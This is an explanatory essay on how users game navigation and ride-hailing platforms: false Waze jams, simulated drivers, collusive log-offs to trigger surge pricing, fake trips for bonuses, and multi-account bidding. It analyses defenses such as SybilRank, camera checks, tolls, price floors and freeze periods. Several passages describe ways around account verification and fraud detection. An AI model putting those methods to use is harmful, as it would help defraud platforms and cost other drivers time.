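The paper's before-and-after screenshots show Waze rerouting one of the researchers' own accounts from the fastest route to a detour around a false jam. The researchers worked in the early morning, watched for real Waze users for miles around, and stopped a test if any came near. These precautions were right, but they mean that the clearest evidence of rerouting comes from tests with no real users nearby. The false jams did not appear on Google Maps, though false accidents did.

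In February 2020 the artist Simon Weckert released a video of himself pulling a handcart with 99 phones through Berlin, including past Google's offices. Google Maps showed the nearly empty streets in red. Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) reports that he spent more than a year borrowing and renting the phones, each with its own Google account and SIM card, and that someone else later produced a false jam with as few as 20. Google replied that it could tell cars from motorcycles in some countries but couldn't yet recognize travel by wagon.

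Weckert got a work of art out of it, and any drivers who turned off to avoid the red streets lost time. The number who did so is unknown. 9to5Google's *Google Maps 'hack' uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* says that the app would have rerouted drivers, but the video shows only the map. The same article reports that the street went back to normal on the map when a real car running Google Maps drove past the cart, which supports Waze's old reply to the residents.

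### What a clear street costs everyone else

Suppose 1,000 drivers cross a neighborhood during the rush hour by either Main Road or Elm Street. Main Road takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 100 cars. Elm Street takes 11 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 50 cars. Everyone follows the app, which splits them so that both roads take equally long. Then a resident of Elm Street fakes a traffic jam there, with a delay of more than nine minutes.

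| | True reports | False jam on Elm Street |
|---|---|---|
| Cars on Main Road | 700 | 1,000 |
| Cars on Elm Street | 300 | 0 |
| Minutes on Main Road | 17 | 20 |
| True minutes on Elm Street | 17 | 11 |

The resident knows that the street is clear and drives down it in 11 minutes instead of 17, saving six minutes. The other 1,000 drivers lose three minutes each, or 50 hours in total. That includes both the 700 who were already on Main Road and the 300 who had to move there.

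Neighbors benefit too. If 40 households drive out during that hour, and we ignore the little traffic they cause themselves, they save 240 minutes in total. That leaves a net loss of 2,760 minutes, or 69 per household. The false jam is worthwhile overall only if an hour of quiet is worth more to each household than 69 minutes of a driver's time. It might be for some, such as Connor's neighbors, who once woke to a line of honking cars and two drivers about to fight. But residents don't bear the drivers' delay, so they have a reason to lie even if the quiet is worth far less to them than that.

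The example also shows a gap in Waze's reply, because a successful false jam diverts the passing cars that would correct it. In the MobiSys experiments, a jam disappeared within two to five minutes once traffic moved at normal speed, but lasted 25 to 30 minutes if nobody drove by. On a quiet street, the first car to correct the false jam may be the resident's own, if she drives with Waze running.

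### Checking who is reporting

Waze gave more weight to users with a good record, but Ben Sinai and colleagues got around this defense by having their simulated drivers behave well for a few hours to collect points. They also randomized the cars' movements to make them look human, but found that the jam appeared even without this precaution. Better analysis of behavior would catch careless attackers, but a patient attacker can evade it by copying honest drivers.

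The app could also check the device. *Ghost Riders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the MobiSys study, describes a way around each of the usual methods. Attackers can create email accounts automatically, rent temporary phone numbers, pay people to solve CAPTCHAs and forge a phone's serial number. When Waze began requiring verification by text message, the researchers got past it with a temporary number. Checking the device is difficult because the attacker controls the phone and therefore everything it reports about itself. The researchers found that several other apps, including Uber, also accepted forged locations.

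Ben Sinai and colleagues suggested asking the mobile carrier whether a phone is near the cell tower it should be using. This counts as verification because the evidence comes from outside the phone. To pass the check, an attacker would need real SIM cards near the target street, where Weckert had 99.

Wang and colleagues proposed a different check, based on which devices have met. Waze's server would tell one phone to broadcast a random code over its WiFi radio, and a nearby phone would prove it was there by sending the code back to the server. In road tests at highway speed, this worked 98 percent of the time at distances under 80 meters. Over months, such meetings would link most real drivers into one large network. Simulated cars have no radios, so they could be linked only to one another and to any real phones the attacker owned.

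An algorithm called SybilRank then searches for accounts with few links to the rest. It starts from a few trusted points, such as hotel WiFi networks at known addresses, and follows links outward at random for a few steps. These walks rarely cross the few links into a cluster of fake accounts. In a simulation with 10,000 real users and 1,000 fake ones, when all the fake accounts depended on one real phone, the algorithm ranked a randomly chosen fake account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one over 98 percent of the time. To reduce this to 50 percent, no better than chance, the attacker needed at least 500 real phones on the road meeting real users.

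The researchers simulated those meetings using a mathematical model of how people encounter one another, since no suitable public data existed. They pointed Waze to the idea but did not report in their 2018 account that Waze had adopted it. A new driver who hasn't met anyone also looks suspicious, though Waze could give new drivers less weight until they have made a trip or two.

The graph makes a crowd of 1,000 simulated cars nearly as expensive as a crowd of real phones. That would stop a student simulating cars on a server, but it does much less against a cart full of real phones. Weckert's phones falsely reported that each of them was a car, but they reported their true locations and could have exchanged codes with every phone that passed.

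### Comparing the map with street cameras

A camera can show that the street contains one man and a cart. *Digital Eyes on the Road* (2026), by Tavori, Turkcan and colleagues at Columbia University, tested this kind of verification across Manhattan. The study used existing software to count vehicles every 15 seconds in low-resolution images that New York's transportation department publishes from its traffic cameras. It compared these counts with speeds that the navigation company TomTom derives from GPS devices. TomTom expresses the current speed on each stretch of road as a fraction of its free-flowing speed.

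For each camera, the system learned how the number of visible vehicles usually varied with congestion on the roads beside it. It then looked for periods when TomTom's data showed more congestion than the number of vehicles could explain. Brief mismatches are common, so it added up the excess over time and raised an alarm only when the total clearly exceeded what was normal for that camera.

The data covered April 21 to 29, 2025. The researchers simulated an attack on TomTom by altering a copy of its data, adding a fixed amount to the congestion on every monitored road from April 26 onward. Adding 0.01, equivalent to a speed drop of 1 percent of the free-flow speed, set off alarms at 18.8 percent of the cameras. Adding 0.05 set off alarms at 91.5 percent of them, and adding 0.10 did so at about 99 percent.

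The results are better than they look in one respect, because the attacks that the system missed were probably too small to matter. To make the 11-minute drive down Elm Street look like 20 minutes, the resident would have to make traffic appear to move at 55 percent of free-flow speed, an addition of 0.45.

In other respects they are worse. The researchers dropped 42 of the 265 usable cameras because their unstable data could raise alarms even when there was no attack, so the rates refer to the remaining 223. If the dropped cameras count as failures, detection at 0.05 falls from 91.5 to 77 percent. Because the cameras prone to false alarms were removed, the study also provides little evidence of how often a city would investigate a jam that turned out to be real. And the simulated attack continued for days, whereas a resident needs the false jam to last only an hour in the morning. A system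 that waits for evidence to accumulate may raise its alarm after the commuters have gone another way.

For streets without a camera, the researchers propose treating a jam on the map as suspicious if cameras on neighboring streets show nothing unusual. They tested this by treating each camera in turn as missing. At the median location, traffic was also busy at one of the five nearest cameras in about 97 percent of the periods when it was busy at the missing camera. The match was worse near some bridges and tunnels. Residents most want a false jam during rush hour, when it could still pass this test because the neighboring streets would be busy anyway. A residential street in Takoma Park is also unlikely to have five traffic cameras nearby.

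Traffic cameras make false jams considerably harder to create. An attacker might tamper with the cameras too, but that generally requires going there or breaking into the city's systems, which is harder to do on a large scale than running scripts. But cameras show only what is on the road, so they can't be used to check where a driver is going, when she needs to arrive or how much it matters if she is late.

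### Drivers who overstate their urgency

Today's apps don't need any of this information, since they offer everyone the quickest route. A central router that controlled the cars could shorten the average trip. *When Competition Helps* (Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz, 2025) uses a standard example with two roads, converted here to minutes. One road always takes 60 minutes, and the other takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. Drivers who choose for themselves all take the second road, since it is never slower, and everyone spends 60 minutes. If half of them took the first road, the other half would need only 30 minutes, and the average would fall to 45.

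The router must then decide who gets the fast road. Suppose saving half an hour is worth $12 to half of the drivers and $4 to the rest. Giving the fast road to the first group would create the most value, but every driver would claim to belong to it. Without a price, the router can only draw lots, as with Ana and Ben's slot, and the time saved is then worth an average of $8 to each driver on the fast road instead of $12.

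An $8 toll on the fast road solves this. Drivers in a hurry pay it and are still $4 better off. Anyone else who claimed to be in a hurry would pay $8 for something worth $4 to them. The router doesn't need drivers to report their urgency, because they reveal it by choosing a road. An older purpose of tolls is to charge drivers for the delay they cause others. A false jam could also reduce that delay in this example. If it added 30 minutes to the apparent time on the second road, drivers would split evenly and save a quarter of their total time without paying anything. But a driver who wants the road to herself has no reason to limit the false delay to 30 minutes.

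A toll measures how much people will pay, which is not quite the same as how urgent their trips are. A nurse who is late for a shift may badly need to save half an hour but not have $8 to spare.

*Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model* (Sakai and Kawase, 2026) studies a router that schedules automated vehicles through a bottleneck. Each passenger picks a preferred arrival slot from a menu. The router lets vehicles through in the order of their requested slots, as fast as the road allows, so at busy times some passengers must arrive earlier or later than they would like. If people who ask for 8:30 are getting 8:50, and people who ask for 8:10 are getting 8:30, a passenger who wants 8:30 can get it by asking for 8:10. Finer slots don't remove this incentive to misreport, because it comes from the queue and not from rounding preferred times to fit the menu.

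Sakai and Kawase prove that without a toll, this gain persists however narrow the slots are. If the toll depends on arrival time and reflects how scarce road space is at that moment, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks with the square of the slot width, under some conditions on demand and costs, so halving the width cuts it to a quarter. In their simulation of 720 vehicles with 12-minute slots, the possible gain was less than 1 percent of a passenger's average cost. The router already controls when vehicles pass, so the toll's only purpose is to encourage honest reporting.

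In the model, passengers differ only in when they want to arrive. Being ten minutes late is equally bad for all of them, so the model doesn't cover someone who exaggerates how much lateness would hurt. In other proposals, drivers do report how much they value their time. In *Pay for intersection priority*, Lin and Jabari (2020) describe a scheme in which vehicles trade places at an intersection and those who go first pay those who wait. They report that this discourages cheating. *Incentive-based Decentralized Routing for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles using Information Propagation* (2021) sets out to show that drivers do best on average by stating their true value of time. It uses simulated groups of 160 vehicles in which the other drivers' reports are random. That result would make the scheme incentive compatible, but an average over other drivers' reports can't establish that it is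 strategyproof.

Tolls can give drivers a reason to lie. The right toll depends on where everyone is going, so a driver might report a false destination to make her own road cheaper or to send other cars elsewhere. *Inducing Approximately Optimal Flow Using Truthful Mediators* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2015) addresses this with a technique from data privacy. The router adds enough random noise to its calculations that no single report has much effect on the tolls or on other drivers' routes. Drivers may ignore the router or lie to it, but they can gain very little by doing so in a large enough network.

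"Large enough" here means a very large number of drivers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the worst-case bound on a driver's gain is $m^{3/2} n^{4/5}$ for $m$ stretches of road and $n$ drivers, when the delay on one stretch can be as high as $n$. Even with just 100 stretches, the bound falls below $n$ only when there are more than $10^{15}$ drivers. Real gains may be far smaller than the bound, but the theorem doesn't show that they are in any actual city.

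A planner could try to avoid tolls by sending half of all autonomous vehicles down the slow road, but Geffner and colleagues point out that passengers on that road would want to take over and switch. Their solution also has no tolls and relies on several companies routing cars over the same roads day after day. If one company sends too many of its cars down the fast road, the others do the same for a while, and the extra congestion leaves the first company worse off than if it hadn't cheated. In the two-road example, this can work if every company controls less than a quarter of the vehicles. It fails with a single planner, which could punish disobedient passengers only by making traffic worse for everybody it serves.

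Central control may also help less than expected. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) considers roads shared by ordinary drivers and autonomous vehicles that try to reduce everyone's total travel time. It proves that, if travel times are convex in traffic (each extra car adds at least as much delay as the one before), a controller coordinating the whole fleet reaches the same equilibrium as vehicles that each choose their own route. A car would then not need to share its passenger's destination, but the passenger would have to accept sometimes taking a slower route to reduce other people's travel time.

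## Ride-hailing drivers who log off together to raise the fare

Unlike navigation apps, ride-hailing apps such as Uber and Lyft need drivers to report whether they are available. Drivers who want work go online, and the app compares the number online in an area with the number of people requesting rides. When there are more requests than drivers, the app raises the fare. This surge pricing should persuade some passengers to wait and some drivers to come from quieter areas.

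Surge pricing treats being online as a report of supply. A driver who sits in an airport parking lot with the app off, waiting for a better fare, is willing to work but reports otherwise. The driver is hiding supply, like the Soviet factory with its undeclared machines, but can reveal it with one tap as soon as the fare rises. Unlike VCG payments, surge pricing can reward hiding, because the fare rises when the app counts fewer drivers. A lone driver can profit from surges by choosing among trips, but creating a surge usually takes a group.

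### What drivers said about it

In August 2017 the University of Warwick publicized a study by Mareike Möhlmann, Ola Henfridsson and Lior Zalmanson, who had interviewed Uber drivers in London and New York and analyzed 1,012 posts from the drivers' forum UberPeople.net. "Guys stay logged off until surge," one driver wrote. When another warned that Uber would find out, the first replied that Uber already knew, "cos it happens every week", and that a mass deactivation was coming soon. Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017), in *Hands on the Wheel*, describe such gaming as one way drivers regain autonomy from the software that manages them. Other ways include guessing how the system works and switching to rival apps.

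Uber told The Telegraph that the behavior was "neither widespread or permissible" and that it had technical safeguards against it, according to Sophos News' *Uber drivers game the system*.

The posts show that drivers understood the trick and urged one another to try it, but not how often anyone did. The figure of 1,012 counts only posts, and nobody recorded how many drivers logged off after reading one or whether the fare moved. Solman (2017), in *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing*, called quotations from the forum "anecdata". The posts could also understate the practice, since drivers with a trick that works have a reason to keep quiet about it. Uber could have settled the question with its log-off data, but its statement gave no figures. The practice could also have been "not widespread" across Uber as a whole but routine at a few airports.

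Better evidence about one airport came in May 2019, when the television station WJLA interviewed drivers at Reagan National, outside Washington. *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) quotes a driver who said that they knew when planes would land and switched off their apps five minutes before, "all of us at the same time". The fare would surge by $10, $12 or sometimes $19, and then they all came back online. According to WJLA's text, reproduced by the Platform Cooperativism Resource Library, 120 to 150 drivers would fill a parking lot and switch off for a minute or two, several times a night. Nearly all the drivers complained that Uber paid too little. Lyft responded that it would deactivate drivers who tampered with surge pricing. A month later, Salon (2019) covered a second report, in which drivers from across the country told similar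 stories.

In the 2021 dissertation *Optimal Strategies in Platform Economies*, Tripathy adds that researchers at Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, said the company had observed the same thing. This deserves some weight because Didi can see who goes offline and when, though the account is second-hand and includes no numbers.

### Looking for log-offs in the fares

Outsiders can't count the drivers, but they can request price estimates from the app. For *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020), Schröder, Storch and colleagues collected about 28 million of these estimates for 137 Uber routes in 59 urban areas between May 31 and June 25, 2019. To isolate the surge fee, they subtracted the part of each fare that depends on the trip's length and duration.

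During rush hour at Reagan National, the surge fee stayed up because traffic slowed the cars and left fewer of them free. Late in the evening, the fee repeatedly jumped and fell back, although the roads were clear. Arriving passengers do not seem to explain these jumps. The researchers estimated demand from the number of seats on each landing plane and found no apparent correlation with the surge fee between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., even at the best-fitting time lags. This and the drivers' own statements make it very likely that the drivers caused many of the jumps.

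The researchers then looked for the same pattern elsewhere. At each location, they separated small, slow price changes, which come from traffic, from large, sudden ones, which come from the surge fee. They measured the size of the sudden changes and their contribution to the total. Six locations, two in New York and one each in Chicago, Montreal, Warsaw and Chennai, resembled Reagan National on both measures. San Francisco's airport had strong but infrequent surges, and Brussels and Johannesburg had no significant surge activity.

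So 137 is the number of routes searched, not the number of places where drivers created shortages. Some later work misses this distinction. For example, *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) cites the study as documenting anomalous shortages at 137 locations.

Even for the six, the argument rests on resemblance, and Schröder and colleagues say that confirming it may require observing the supply of drivers directly. A similar pattern could arise without any scheming by the drivers. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) mentions research by Freund and van Ryzin in which the number of drivers rises and falls in cycles just because the pricing rule has only two prices.

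### Twelve drivers and a threshold of nine

Suppose twelve drivers are waiting at an airport and twelve passengers want a ride at the normal fare of $20. If fewer than nine drivers are online, the fare rises to $30. When all twelve are online, each driver earns $20 and the group earns $240, before the platform's cut.

If one driver logs off, the other eleven stay online and the fare doesn't change. It takes four drivers logging off together to raise it to $30. The eight still online take the first eight passengers at that fare. The four then log back on before the fare drops and share any passengers who are left, so their earnings depend on how many of the twelve passengers will pay $30.

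| Passengers who will pay $30 | Earnings of each visible driver | Average earnings of each hidden driver | Earnings of all twelve | Hidden driver's gain from returning early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $30 | $0 | $240 | $20 |
| 10 | $30 | $15 | $300 | $5 |
| 11 | $30 | $22.50 | $330 | −$2.50 |
| 12 | $30 | $30 | $360 | −$10 |

In the last column, a hidden driver comes back before anyone has been picked up. That puts nine drivers online, which cancels the surge and guarantees the returning driver $20.

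With ten willing passengers, the group gains $60, but each hidden driver loses $5 compared with an honest evening. Each of the four hidden drivers would earn more by returning early, but the surge requires all four to stay offline. The scheme can survive if the drivers take turns hiding, since each then averages $25 a round. A driver who breaks the agreement gains $5 once but, if the others then abandon it, loses an average of $5 in every later round. For someone who waits in the same lot several times a night, those losses would outweigh the gain.

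With eleven or twelve willing passengers, the drivers don't need to trust one another as much, because a hidden driver who returned early would earn less. They only need to log off together, since no driver gains by logging off alone. The surge displayed in the app can serve as the signal. Yu and colleagues quote a Los Angeles driver who wanted people to take turns at the airport entrance holding a sign that said "stay logged off until 2.5x".

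The drivers in this example know that the threshold is nine. Wang and Fielbaum note that the theoretical studies of log-offs also assume the pricing rule is known. Real drivers have to guess, which may be why everyone at Reagan National switched off instead of the minimum number. Having everyone switch off also shares the gain more evenly, but drivers are still tempted to cheat. If all twelve log off and ten passengers will pay $30, each driver can expect $25, while one who secretly stays online is sure of $30.

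Schröder and colleagues find a similar pattern in a model with two drivers. When demand and the possible surge fee are low, both stay online, although they would earn more if both logged off. At somewhat higher levels, each wants to log off if the other does. When demand is high, both log off without needing an agreement. Each driver in that model is half the supply, so one can raise the fare alone, which no single driver can do in a lot with 150 cars.

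Four drivers acting together can manipulate the threshold rule in the example, but three or fewer cannot. Strategyproof mechanisms can have the same weakness. In the slot example, the hour was worth 8 to Ana and 5 to Ben, so under the second-price rule Ana pays 5 and comes out 3 ahead. If she pays Ben 2 to report zero, she pays the planner nothing and comes out 6 ahead. Ben gains 2, and the planner loses the 5 it would have collected. Testing whether one user can gain by lying therefore reveals little about whether users who can coordinate, for example in a forum or a parking lot, can gain by lying together.

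### When hiding costs the drivers money

Yu and colleagues show that drivers can get stuck in a pattern of log-offs that makes them all poorer. In their model, drivers and passengers arrive in an area at steady rates, and the platform can change the fare only gradually. All the drivers log off when the fare falls to a low level. With no drivers available, the platform raises the fare. Once the fare reaches a high level, they all return, and the platform lowers it again because there are now too many drivers.

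In the main example, passengers' values for a trip are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the steady fare that is best for everyone together is 0.8. Suppose drivers instead log off when the fare falls to 0.3 and return when it reaches 0.9. A driver who comes online before the others is the only car in the area, so the next passenger is probably a long way off. A driver who logs off before the others has to wait unpaid for the next peak, which isn't worth it. The pattern is therefore an equilibrium, but the drivers' total earnings, after subtracting the cost of waiting, are only 0.161 per unit of time, compared with 0.7325 at the steady fare.

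The drivers lose so much because they are offline for half of each cycle while new drivers keep arriving. To find passengers for everyone, the platform must arrange rides at twice the normal rate in the other half, which it can do only by letting the fare fall far below 0.8. Some drivers get close to 0.9, but many get much less, and the average wait is longer. Passengers as a group gain, with their surplus rising from 0.1 to 0.2375, because most of those who get a ride pay less. This gain partly reflects the model's assumption that people who find no car leave at once, which leaves out time spent waiting at the curb. The total benefit to drivers and passengers falls by about half.

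Yu and colleagues prove that drivers lose from every stable cycle of this kind if the market is dense enough, under a mild condition on how much passengers value a ride. When the fare rises and falls at the same speed, "dense enough" means that demand would less than double if pickups took no time and the fare fell by the value of the time drivers now spend on them. This condition likely holds where cars arrive within a few minutes.

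In the twelve-driver example, by contrast, hiding could pay, mainly because the four hidden drivers returned and took their passengers before the fare reacted. In the model by Yu and colleagues, the fare falls while most of the crowd is still waiting for a ride. Yu and colleagues also compare the cycle with the best steady fare, whereas the drivers at Reagan National were comparing their switch-offs with fares they considered too low. So short switch-offs may well have earned them more, even if endless cycling would not.

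### Caps and price floors

After the reports about Reagan National, Uber limited the maximum surge fee there, according to Schröder and colleagues. In their data, the fee still surged repeatedly, each time to the same height. They argue that a cap can make the problem worse when passengers are sensitive to price, because a large surge drives away passengers and hurts the drivers who hid, while a smaller one keeps those passengers. Suppose a cap in the twelve-driver example lowers the surge fare from $30 to $28, and all twelve passengers now accept it instead of ten. Each hidden driver's earnings then rise from $15 to $28.

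Yu and colleagues recommend a price floor instead. In their main example, five passengers arrive for every driver. At a fare of 0.8, one passenger in five accepts, so there is one ride for each driver. Drivers who spend half the time offline need twice as many passengers when they return, and demand doubles only when the fare falls to 0.6. With a floor of 0.65, for example, the platform can't find rides for all the waiting drivers before the next time they log off, so the backlog of drivers grows and the cycle can't repeat. Any floor between 0.6 and 0.8 therefore rules out every stable cycle of this type.

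More generally, let $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ be the speeds at which the fare rises and falls, and let $D^*$ be demand at the best steady fare. The floor must be below that fare but high enough that demand at the floor stays under

$$\left(1 + \frac{\ell_-}{\ell_+}\right) D^*.$$

If the fare rises twice as fast as it falls, drivers are offline for only a third of the cycle. Demand then has to rise by only half for the cycle to continue, so the floor in the example must be above 0.7.

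The result covers only drivers who log off at one price and return at another, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that more complicated schemes might still work. A floor also doesn't stop the fare from jumping quickly. In the twelve-driver example, the fare never falls below $20, but drivers can still profit from hiding because the fare rises to $30.

Slower price increases would deal with the jump, but drivers can still profit by waiting offline whenever the fare rises faster than the value of their time, which is about 33 cents a minute for someone who earns $20 an hour. Yu and colleagues regard capping fare increases at that rate as unrealistic, because the fare could then hardly respond to real shortages.

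### Bonuses and freeze periods

*Driver collusion in ride-hailing platforms*, by Tripathy, Bai and Heese, takes the fares as given and models how many drivers a group would show online if its members shared their earnings equally. The full model is in Tripathy's dissertation. The group hides drivers only when passengers mind waiting moderately, and it hides just enough to trigger the surge, as in the twelve-driver example. If passengers care mostly about price, too many refuse the surge fare, and if they hate waiting, the apparent shortage drives them away.

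The platform may not object. In the example, ten willing passengers pay $300 in total when drivers hide and $240 when they don't, so a platform that takes a fixed percentage earns more from the artificial surge. Tripathy suggests these gains may explain why platforms have not acted more forcefully.

*Hiding in plain sight*, a later paper by the same three researchers (Bai, Heese and Tripathy, 2023), is more pessimistic. It finds that collusion can substantially harm both the platform and its customers, especially when potential demand is large and few drivers are nearby. In this model the platform also chooses its fares, which probably explains the difference, because a platform that has already set the fares that suit it best has little to gain when drivers push them up.

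Tripathy analyzes a bonus for drivers who stay online after finishing a trip. With the bonus, honest drivers must earn as much as they would by hiding. With ten willing passengers, drivers who take turns hiding average $25, so the bonus must be at least $5 a ride. The platform would then pay its drivers as much as they earned by hiding but collect $240 from passengers instead of $300, so it would do better to tolerate the hiding. In general, such a bonus is worth paying only if honest drivers bring in at least as much total revenue as colluding ones.

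Bai and colleagues conclude that drivers' total pay should rise with the number of drivers available. The rule in the example violates this principle, because the twelve drivers can earn $300 when four log off but only $240 when all are online. In their model, a bonus that follows the principle often performs nearly as well as the best possible pricing policy. They also advise platforms to assume that every driver would collude, because this costs little if few would, while ignoring widespread collusion can be expensive.

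A freeze period locks drivers out of the app for a while after they log off. If it lasts until the passengers have gone, the four hidden drivers in the example earn nothing, and the other eight earn $240 between them. That is what all twelve would have earned honestly, so there is no gain to share. Tripathy proves that a long enough freeze always ends the collusion in the model, at no direct cost to the platform. A freeze may inconvenience honest drivers who take a break, so the platform should make it no longer than necessary.

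The proof assumes that colluding drivers log off after each trip, but a group could rotate more slowly. Suppose the threshold in the example were ten instead of nine, so that three hidden drivers were enough. Three drivers could take the whole evening off while the other nine earned $30 each per round, or $270 in total. If all twelve took turns taking evenings off, each would average $22.50 a round instead of $20, and an hour-long freeze would make no difference.

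Drivers can also stay online and refuse the work. Yu and colleagues cite news reports that couriers for the food delivery app DoorDash had been declining jobs together until the app offered at least $7. DoorDash raises the pay after each refusal, on the assumption that couriers know better than the company what the job is worth to them. That works if each courier decides separately, but refusals agreed on in advance reflect only the pay couriers hope to get.

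## Fake trips and false locations on ride-hailing apps

While the drivers at Reagan National hid their cars from the app, other drivers report fake trips. A driver working with an accomplice or using a second account books a ride that nobody takes and records it as completed to collect a bonus.

Suppose an app pays drivers a bonus of 100 for completing ten rides, and a driver's accomplice books all ten at a fare of 10 each. On each ride, the app keeps a 20 percent commission of 2 and passes 8 to the driver, who refunds the accomplice's full fare. The pair lose 20 in commission over the ten rides, so they make a profit of 80 after the bonus.

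Faking all the rides is profitable if the bonus exceeds the total commission, which is 20 here. A smaller bonus can still tempt a driver who is just short of the target, because after nine real rides a single fake one costs 2 and earns the whole bonus. *When apps are gamified, workers rarely win* (Ilagan, 2024) describes a food-delivery rider in Manila who earned 1,372 pesos from 22 deliveries in one day, plus a 200-peso bonus for reaching a certain number of trips. If the 1,372 pesos were what remained after a 20 percent commission, faking all 22 deliveries would have cost 343 pesos, more than the bonus, even without counting the price of the food. Faking only the last one would have cost about 16 pesos on the same basis.

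A genuine passenger normally verifies that a trip took place, because she would complain if the app charged her for a ride she didn't take, but an accomplice won't complain. Similarly, the procurement office in Ovruch didn't complain about its missing potatoes.

### Uber's bonuses in China

In 2015 Uber was spending heavily to win drivers and passengers in China. By one account in Quartz's *Fake drivers and passengers are boosting Uber's growth in China*, it paid drivers 300 yuan for every 30 trips and 400 for every 40. A June 2015 Bloomberg story, reprinted in Macau Daily Times as *One driver explains how he's helping rip off Uber*, describes how drivers could fake a trip. A driver could buy a hacked phone that ran several Uber accounts, book a ride with one account and accept it with another. Drivers could use this to get paid for the drive to the airport, where a real passenger was waiting.

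Drivers without such a phone could find a professional booker, known as a "nurse", in an invitation-only forum. The nurse requested a ride near the driver, or "patient", who drove the route alone. The nurse paid Uber, and the driver repaid the fare plus a fee of about $1.60. Uber's bonus to the driver could be three times the fare. With a $5 fare and a 20 percent commission, the driver would pay the nurse $6.60, receive $4 and a bonus of up to $15 from Uber, and make up to $12.40 before fuel.

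Uber was also giving passengers free rides, and sellers on the shopping site Taobao offered iPhones modified to look like a new customer's phone each time. If Uber pays the fare, each ride in the ten-ride example earns the pair 8 instead of costing them 2.

Nobody had a reliable estimate of how common fake trips were. Uber told Bloomberg that fraud made up less than 10 percent of its bookings in China and would soon fall below 0.5 percent. A month later, China Daily's *Phantom rides leave Uber drivers in a quandary* (2015) gave Uber's figure as about 3 percent, while several media reports had said 30 to 40 percent. The 3 percent came from Uber's own detection system, so it left out any fake trips the system missed. Uber had mixed incentives because it was paying for fake trips, but they also inflated the figure of almost a million trips a day in China that its chief executive had just given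 investors.

Three percent of a million trips a day is 30,000 fake trips. China Daily put the possible loss at more than 2.7 million yuan a day, or about 90 yuan per fake trip. Uber had cut its bonus from 50 yuan a trip to 30, so the bonus alone would explain only a third of that loss.

The cut can't have done much to stop the nurses. They charged about 10 yuan, so at a 20 percent commission a fake trip with a 30-yuan bonus still made a profit, before fuel, if the fare was under 100 yuan. Uber's other measures seem to have worked better. It permanently barred drivers it caught and updated its software, and the driver at the center of Bloomberg's story said that safe fake trips were getting harder to find. But Motherboard later reported that fraud persisted at Uber and at its rival Didi, which had told Bloomberg that it had "almost no false bookings". Drivers used software that simulated the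 car's movements while they sat at home.

### Fake orders in Indonesia and Singapore

Fake orders were so common in Indonesia that drivers had a word for them, *opik*, from "order fictive". According to the South China Morning Post's *Who pays when Indonesian ride-sharing fraud goes full throttle?*, a scooter driver for the Indonesian app Gojek was waiting at a Jakarta railway station when he received an order to deliver a locomotive, which he cancelled.

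In early 2018 Jakarta police arrested ten drivers for the rival app Grab and two people who had placed fake orders for them. The Jakarta Post (2018) put Grab's loss at 600 million rupiah, or $44,700, over three months. A year later the police arrested four people who had each registered up to 30 fake Gojek accounts, according to The Jakarta Post's *Ride-hailing app drivers caught faking orders, earning Rp 10 million per day* (2019). A police spokesman quoted in Coconuts' *Police arrest 4 who allegedly scammed up to IDR10 million a day* said a fake account earned about 350,000 rupiah (roughly $25) a day. At that rate, 30 accounts would earn 10.5 million rupiah a day, close to the 10 million in both headlines.

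Honest drivers lose rides and bonuses to these schemes. A fake order sometimes goes to an honest driver instead of the accomplice, and the fake passenger then cancels. Such cancellations used to lower the honest driver's completion rate, which affects the weekly bonus. In June 2018, Grab announced that cancellations within 30 seconds would no longer count toward that rate (Grab, 2018).

The same announcement said that fraud could affect up to 20 percent of Indonesian rides "if left unchecked", and that Grab had cut fraud on its own app by 80 percent since 2017. It attributed the drop to software that predicts risky rides and looks for networks of linked accounts, and to rewards for drivers who report cheats. The 80 percent is hard to interpret because Grab gave no starting level. Coconuts' *Grab fires tens of thousands of drivers in Indonesia over fraudulent activities* reports that Grab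 also cut ties with tens of thousands of Indonesian drivers, so the problem was certainly not confined to a few gangs.

INDEF, a Jakarta research institute, found that 61 percent of drivers knew colleagues who had made fraudulent bookings, according to Marketing Magazine. This is weak evidence of how many rides are fake. If every driver knows fifty others and one driver in fifty cheats, most drivers will know at least one who does.

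The best-documented recent case involves parcel deliveries for Grab, which pays its couriers in Singapore a fee when they attempt a delivery but can't complete it. Mothership (2026) reports that five drivers used 24 accounts to claim for 5,540 false deliveries, and that one of them, who made 1,054 of the claims in seven weeks, never picked the items up. The total loss was more than S$58,000, or about S$10.50 per claim. An internal audit covering May 1 to July 11, 2025 exposed the scheme. Over those ten weeks, the claims averaged only about three a day per account, which may explain why the drivers wanted so many accounts.

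The Singapore Police Force's *Four Men To Be Charged For Cheating Involving Fraudulent Grab Claims* (2025) refers to "fake Grab accounts", but Mothership describes borrowed accounts whose owners received a share of the money. The courts began sentencing the men in 2026. One got ten weeks in jail (The Star, *Jail for second man who was part of Grab driver group*, 2026), and the man who had shown the others the loophole was sentenced in May (Malay Mail, 2026).

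### One bidder posing as two

VCG payments are more carefully designed than bonuses and commissions, but they don't solve this problem either. Suppose a planner has two seats left on a shared van. A bidder values the pair at 9, a rival values it at 10, and neither has any use for a single seat. If both are honest, the rival gets the seats and pays 9.

Now the bidder opens a second account, and each account bids 9 for one seat. Their bids total 18, compared with the rival's 10, so the planner gives each account a seat. Without one of the accounts, the planner would give both seats to the rival, and the other participants would get a total value of 10. With that account they get 9, so each account pays 10 − 9 = 1. The bidder gets both seats for 2 and gains 7, although the rival valued them more. If each account had bid 10, the bidder would have paid nothing.

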